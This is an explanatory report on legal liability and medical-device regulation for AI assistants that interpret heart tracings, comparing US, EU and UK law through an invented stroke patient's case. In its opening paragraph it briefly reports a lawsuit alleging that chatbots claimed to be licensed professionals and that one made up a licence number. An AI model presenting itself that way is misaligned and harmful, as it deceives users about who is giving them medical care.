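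Several states have passed laws against falsely presenting AI as a licensed professional. Since January 1, 2026, California has applied its rules on false medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. They may not use terms in advertising or in the product that falsely imply a licensed person is providing the care. ArentFox Schiff names Delaware and Tennessee among the other states with new statutes. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under its Medical Practice Act, alleging that its chatbots claimed to be licensed professionals and that one made up a licence number.

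These laws help Martin less than they may appear to, because his assistant never claimed to be a doctor. An older California law, which bars anyone without a licence from diagnosing illness, fits his case better. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and Winters makes this argument. But no court appears to have decided whether a company practises medicine when its software reads a tracing. Winters also relies on the state's new AI licensing rules, but his embolism happened about six months before they took effect, so OpenAI will surely object.

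Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law. That would settle the main dispute in *Garcia* in Martin's favour. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their tool, provided they publish information about how the model works and where it fails. It might protect the company behind the clinic's summary tool, but not the provider of Martin's assistant, since he isn't a professional. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so other senators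 would have to take over their work on the bills.

### Who should bear the loss

Doctors want developers to carry more of the liability, and Vaidya reported that provider groups told the FDA so in October. The AMA then set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and health systems, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can make a customer cover the seller's legal losses.

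In November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended and still harm a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to publish their products' limits and performance data. When a hospital or insurer requires staff to use a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for the tool's errors. The doctor in Martin's case would have a fair argument for protection under this policy if the summary tool had hidden the original tracing. The argument would be much weaker if the tracing was one click away, because legal protection would give doctors less reason to check it.

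The insurance proposal would help Martin most, because it would give him someone to collect from if the app developer went out of business. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That overstates the law on chatbots so far, because the main rulings have only allowed cases to continue.

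Developers argue that they can't control what people do with general information, and that if they had to pay for every bad outcome, they would withdraw answers that help many people. Their concern about access is reasonable, since some users have no doctor to ask. Device makers and business groups are also resisting new burdens. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to consider the harm from sending people to care needlessly as well as the harm from failing to send people who need it.

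The Chamber's point applies even more strongly to lawsuits. Someone like Martin can sue over a missed stroke, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary doctor's visit, so a company that worries only about lawsuits will have its assistant send nearly everyone to a doctor.

How much that matters depends on how well the assistant does the task. In the invented figures above, 18 preventable strokes at $1 million each come to $18 for every tracing that users upload. Few companies would read tracings for free if each one cost them $18 in liability, and users would lose little if they stopped, given how badly assistants read them. Explaining what AF is, or telling a person with palpitations and chest pain to call an ambulance, carries much less risk of error and helps more people, so the same liability rule would give companies far less reason to stop offering these answers. A rule that made providers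 pay for wrong readings of a user's own heart signal, but exempted general explanations, would focus liability on the least accurate answers.

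## Device rules and product liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

American courts are still deciding whether a chat assistant is a product. The European Union largely settled that question in 2024, when it adopted a Product Liability Directive that covers software placed on the market from December 9, 2026. EU device law is stricter than US law about software that counts as a medical device, but it gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant a better argument that its product doesn't count as one.

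### How the maker's purpose decides device status

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that the maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting a disease. The intended purpose is the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation, the maker's review of the evidence that the product works. In the United States, the FDA can also consider a product's design and what the maker knows about its use, neither of which the EU definition mentions.

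The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of an earlier version of these rules in 2012. Brain Products had tried to stop a rival, BioSemi, from selling a system for recording the brain's electrical activity that was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not sell the system for medical use. The court ruled that equipment for studying the body's processes is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An AI company could make the same argument about an assistant that can read an ECG picture but isn't sold for that purpose.

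The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states, explains in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) how the Regulation applies to software. Its guidance isn't legally binding. The group revised the document in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The examples below are from a May 2025 draft of that revision.

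| Software | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Smartwatch app that alerts the user to irregular heartbeats in order to detect an arrhythmia | Yes |
| Software that interprets ECGs | Yes |
| App that calculates a member of the public's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease | Yes |
| Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment for an individual, to a clinician or a patient | Yes |
| Fitness app with no medical purpose | No |
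| Medical literature, or treatment pathways not directed at an individual | No |
| Email, messaging and word processing | No |

The EU has no counterpart to the American exclusion for software that supports clinicians' decisions or to the FDA's policy on general wellness products. The MDCG states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. A harmless app with a medical purpose is therefore a device, and evidence that chat assistants miss nearly all AF does not bring them under the Regulation.

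OpenAI said in January that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer would matter more in the EU than in the United States, but promotional statements also define a product's intended purpose, and a company that advertised help with monitoring a heart condition would contradict its own disclaimer. ChatGPT also gave a newspaper columnist letter grades for heart health, which is close to what the cardiovascular risk app in the table does, though OpenAI never offered grading as a feature.

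Adding a function can change a product's regulatory status. In the MDCG's example, an extension that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recorder is a medical device. A button labelled "Check my ECG for AF" in a chat assistant would be much the same. The rest of the assistant could stay outside the Regulation, because the guidance allows makers to divide software into medical and non-medical modules. But the maker would have to test the medical module together with the chat window through which people use it. This design would suit a company that wants to put an approved rhythm detector inside an assistant.

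### Rule 11 and the risk classes

Devices fall into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can generally certify class I software themselves. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must examine the maker's quality system and technical evidence before the product goes on sale. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

Rule 11 of the Regulation classifies software by the harm that decisions based on its output could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

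A literal reading of the rule would put many heart-signal detectors in class III, because a missed case of atrial fibrillation can lead to a fatal stroke. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) narrows the rule to harm that wrong information is reasonably likely to cause. It also gives manufacturers a classification grid, which it describes as illustrative.

| State of the patient | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software only informs clinical management |
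|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Neither | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The lowest class in the grid is IIa, so a maker can't self-certify software that interprets a user's heart signal for diagnosis, even if the output is modestly worded.

The closest classification example to a rhythm detector is a mobile app that analyses a user's heartbeat, detects abnormalities and informs a physician. The MDCG treats the condition as critical and puts the app in class IIb if the information is meant to guide the physician's diagnosis. The examples do not include a watch that alerts only the wearer. Its maker could argue for class IIa on the grounds that AF in someone who feels well is serious but not critical, and that the alert merely prompts a visit to a doctor. The argument for class IIb is that no physician is there to catch an error in an alert sent only to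 the patient.

If a company intends its chat assistant to name AF from an uploaded tracing, "You have AF" is a diagnosis, so the assistant would be in class IIb if AF is serious and class III if it is critical. "This may be AF, so ask a doctor to read it" fits the middle column better and would lower the class by one step. But an assistant's wording varies between conversations, and the strictest rule that applies to a product determines its class. If the company also intended the assistant to tell people with chest pain whether they were having a heart attack, class III would be hard to avoid, because the MDCG puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images in that class.

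European buyers may learn less than American ones about how a detector performed. The EU requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so a watch app in class IIa or IIb can be sold without one. In the United States, special controls require the maker to give users a summary of the clinical tests.

The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *New MDCG guidelines put online stores and software developers on the medtech regulatory radar* (2025) that separate MDCG guidance also treats app platform providers, such as app stores, as economic operators with their own obligations under device law. A store could therefore have to check that a heart app sold as a device carries the CE mark, which shows that the maker has declared the product compliant.

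### The proposed revision of the Regulation

In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would reword Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the class of software to its clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with limited impact on patients. Lawyers expect little change. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the new wording largely confirms the industry's existing view that almost all medical software belongs in at least class IIa.

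The revision is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began examining it article by article in March 2026. The European Parliament was then aiming to vote early in 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on November 25 that it would vote in December. Parliament's public health committee has approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

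Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing bodies, objects to the governments' position and warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members are paid to carry out such checks, so they have an interest in the outcome, but a notified body's examination is the main protection that EU device law gives buyers before a product goes on sale.

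### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Under Rule 11, practically all AI software that interprets heart signals for a medical purpose meets both conditions. A detector that follows only fixed rules written by engineers may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

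MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explains that EU device rules and the AI Act can apply to the same product, and that one notified body can assess it under both. The guidance also covers product changes that the maker has planned in advance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*), which is important for software whose underlying model changes every few months.

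Some of the Act's duties, such as managing risk and keeping technical records, overlap with device law. Others go further, requiring a maker to use training and test data that represent the product's users, build in automatic logs, design the system so that humans can oversee it, and declare its accuracy in the instructions. For a PPG detector, the data would need to include enough people with dark skin to reveal a modest difference in performance. Logs would help someone like Martin, the invented stroke patient who must prove what an assistant told him.

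These duties have not started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Products already on sale by then will generally come under the duties only if their makers significantly change the design.

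The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply in their present form to medical devices. The Commission's proposal to revise device law would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so that most of these duties would no longer apply directly to such devices. CPME, which represents European doctors, quotes the reason for this change in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026): applying both laws in parallel could create overlapping requirements and "stifle innovation".

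A general-purpose assistant whose maker disclaims medical use is mostly outside the high-risk rules, because these also depend on intended purpose. The Act separately lists emergency healthcare triage systems as high-risk, and the December 2027 date applies to them. An assistant promoted for deciding who needs an ambulance could fall into that category, but there is a good argument that one that merely answers such questions does not.

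Other duties apply regardless of the maker's disclaimers. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Assistants must make clear to users that they are AI. These duties do not require a developer to measure how often its model misses AF.

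The developer of Martin's heart app, however, would be responsible for the system as if they had made it, because that rule applies to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The information that the model's developer must supply would help the app developer find out that the model reads tracings badly, if the model's developer had tested this.

### The new Product Liability Directive

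Device rules apply mainly before anyone has been hurt, while the Product Liability Directive governs compensation afterwards. An injured person must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers only products that companies first supply or put into use after December 8, 2026, a date that a recent correction to the text clarified, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

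Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a watch or on a company's servers and whether or not the user pays. The main exception is free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. Covington (2025) expects the directive to increase the number of claims, partly because it covers software and AI and partly because people can also claim for psychological harm. A major update can count as a new product, so an assistant launched years ago could come under the directive when its maker replaces the model.

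The directive does not fully remove the American dispute over products and speech, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make the Austrian newspaper *Krone* a defective product. A reader had a toxic reaction after following a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A provider could compare a general explanation of AF to that column, but the comparison is weak for an uploaded tracing, because the software processes the user's own measurement and nobody wrote the answer in advance.

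A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. This greatly weakens the disclaimer, because even if a company persuades a device regulator that it never intended its assistant to read ECGs, a court may still find that it could have foreseen people uploading them.

Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* and Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* list the procedural changes, which may matter most to someone suing an AI company:

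- If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
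- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

A company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a clause capping damages at $100 would have no effect on such a claim.

If Martin lived in Germany, used assistants and a watch placed on the market after December 8, and had his stroke in 2027, three results would differ from those in California. He wouldn't have to prove that the assistant's software is a product, although the provider could still argue that its answer was only information. A court could order the provider to disclose its ECG tests and would presume a defect if the provider withheld them. The provider and the app developer would each owe full compensation for a defect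 they shared, including for the part the doctor's mistake contributed, so the app developer's bankruptcy would not reduce what Martin could recover. Causation might be decided as in California. The court could presume the link because a stroke is a typical result of missed AF, but on the invented figures a correct answer would have prevented his stroke only 39% of the time, which the provider could use to rebut the presumption. The presumption would help him most if the evidence were too weak to support any such figure. A court could still reduce his compensation because he ignored an unexplained result, and his claim against the doctor would depend on German negligence law.

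### Which member states are ready

A directive takes full effect only through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of them had published draft bills. That month, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were making little progress and that national differences were emerging among the others. It is unclear how many will meet the deadline.

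If a state fails to write a directive into national law on time, an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. This might let a judge treat software as a product but would probably not create a new presumption. Martin could then sue the state for the delay, but that would mean a second difficult case.

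### How the United Kingdom regulates heart software

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. A rhythm detector would probably be in class IIa under an older rule on monitoring vital body processes, but much other medical software is in class I, which lets makers certify their own products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in Northern Ireland.

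The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set out its position on chat assistants in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A model intended only for general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that people can use it medically.

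Later documents leave less room for disclaimers. The NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* warns developers that the MHRA interprets the elements of an intended purpose "as broadly as possible". MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, which mainly covers software that transcribes consultations, states that a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" is not acceptable evidence if the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on websites and in advertisements. The guidance also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and says makers should first design out foreseeable misuse. For an assistant that people use to read ECGs, that would mean changing how it responds to a tracing, for example by declining to name a rhythm, before adding a warning.

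The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme that tests regulation on real products, notes that a maker's intent does not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails. A product meant only to summarise a heart tracing may start interpreting it when a user asks. The workshop behind the report looked for wording that would separate medical from non-medical AI.

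The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) proposed broader changes on September 10, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one proposal to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first operate under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorisation as its performance justified it. The commission also wants continuous monitoring after release, a way for the public to search for safety information about particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers.

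According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also wants to update the definition of a medical device to make clearer when AI products fall within it. It found that makers self-declare many AI devices as class I, which leaves regulators with little knowledge of their risks, and that some may need more scrutiny before release. The new definition would matter more for general-purpose assistants, because staged authorisation and monitoring apply only to products that count as devices.

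The commission's research partner ran workshops with 78 members of the public, who ranked accuracy first and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI in healthcare. A chat assistant interpreting a tracing at home provides neither. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations.

### Product liability in the United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it probably doesn't cover a chat assistant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concludes in a legal statement that this strict liability typically applies only to AI embedded in a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Martin could therefore sue the maker of his watch under the Act but would have to prove that the assistant's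 provider was negligent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects courts to extend existing principles case by case.

A British negligence claim would meet the same obstacle over causation as a Californian one. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected a claim by a man whose doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one. The delay had cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, but because the chance was below half to begin with, he could not show that the mistake had probably changed the outcome. Martin's claim, with a starting chance of 39%, would fail for the same reason. However, British law would prevent the provider from using its contract to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence.

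The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It opened a consultation on October 8, 2026, that runs until January 14, 2027. Its *Product liability* sets out the provisional proposals, several of which are close to the EU's new rules.

| Question | EU directive | UK Act of 1987 | Law Commission's proposals |
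|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover software supplied online? | Yes | Generally no | Yes, including AI systems |
| Can the court presume a defect? | Yes | No | Yes, and the producer could rebut it |
| Can the court presume causation? | Yes | No | No general presumption among the key proposals, but some sharing of risk in exceptionally difficult cases |
| Final time limit for injuries that appear late | 25 years | 10 years | 25 years |

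The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law, so a British user injured in the next year or two will almost certainly have to rely on the present rules. Northern Ireland is again an exception because it must implement the EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A user there could therefore have a stronger claim over the same wrong answer than a user in Great Britain.

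### Whether Europeans can use the health features

OpenAI has never offered its connected health service in the EU or the UK, and Notebookcheck reported that it was still blocked there after the American launch in July. Anthropic and Microsoft also introduced their health data connections for users in the United States.

Euronews (2026) linked OpenAI's exclusion of Europe to stricter health and data rules there, but OpenAI does not appear to have given its own explanation. The link is plausible because EU and UK data protection law treats health data as a special category that companies usually need explicit consent to process. Device law would also be a risk, since Rule 11 would probably require a notified body's assessment before sale if a regulator decided that comments on a user's heart data had a medical purpose. Part of the service may be unavailable for a simpler reason, which is that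 its medical records come from American hospitals and OpenAI would need new partners in each country.

Despite the restriction, Europeans can still type a question about their hearts into ordinary ChatGPT or upload a picture of an ECG tracing, although reading ECG pictures is the task at which assistants have done worst in published tests. They cannot connect their medical records or months of pulse data, which might have given the assistant their age, medicines and other illnesses.
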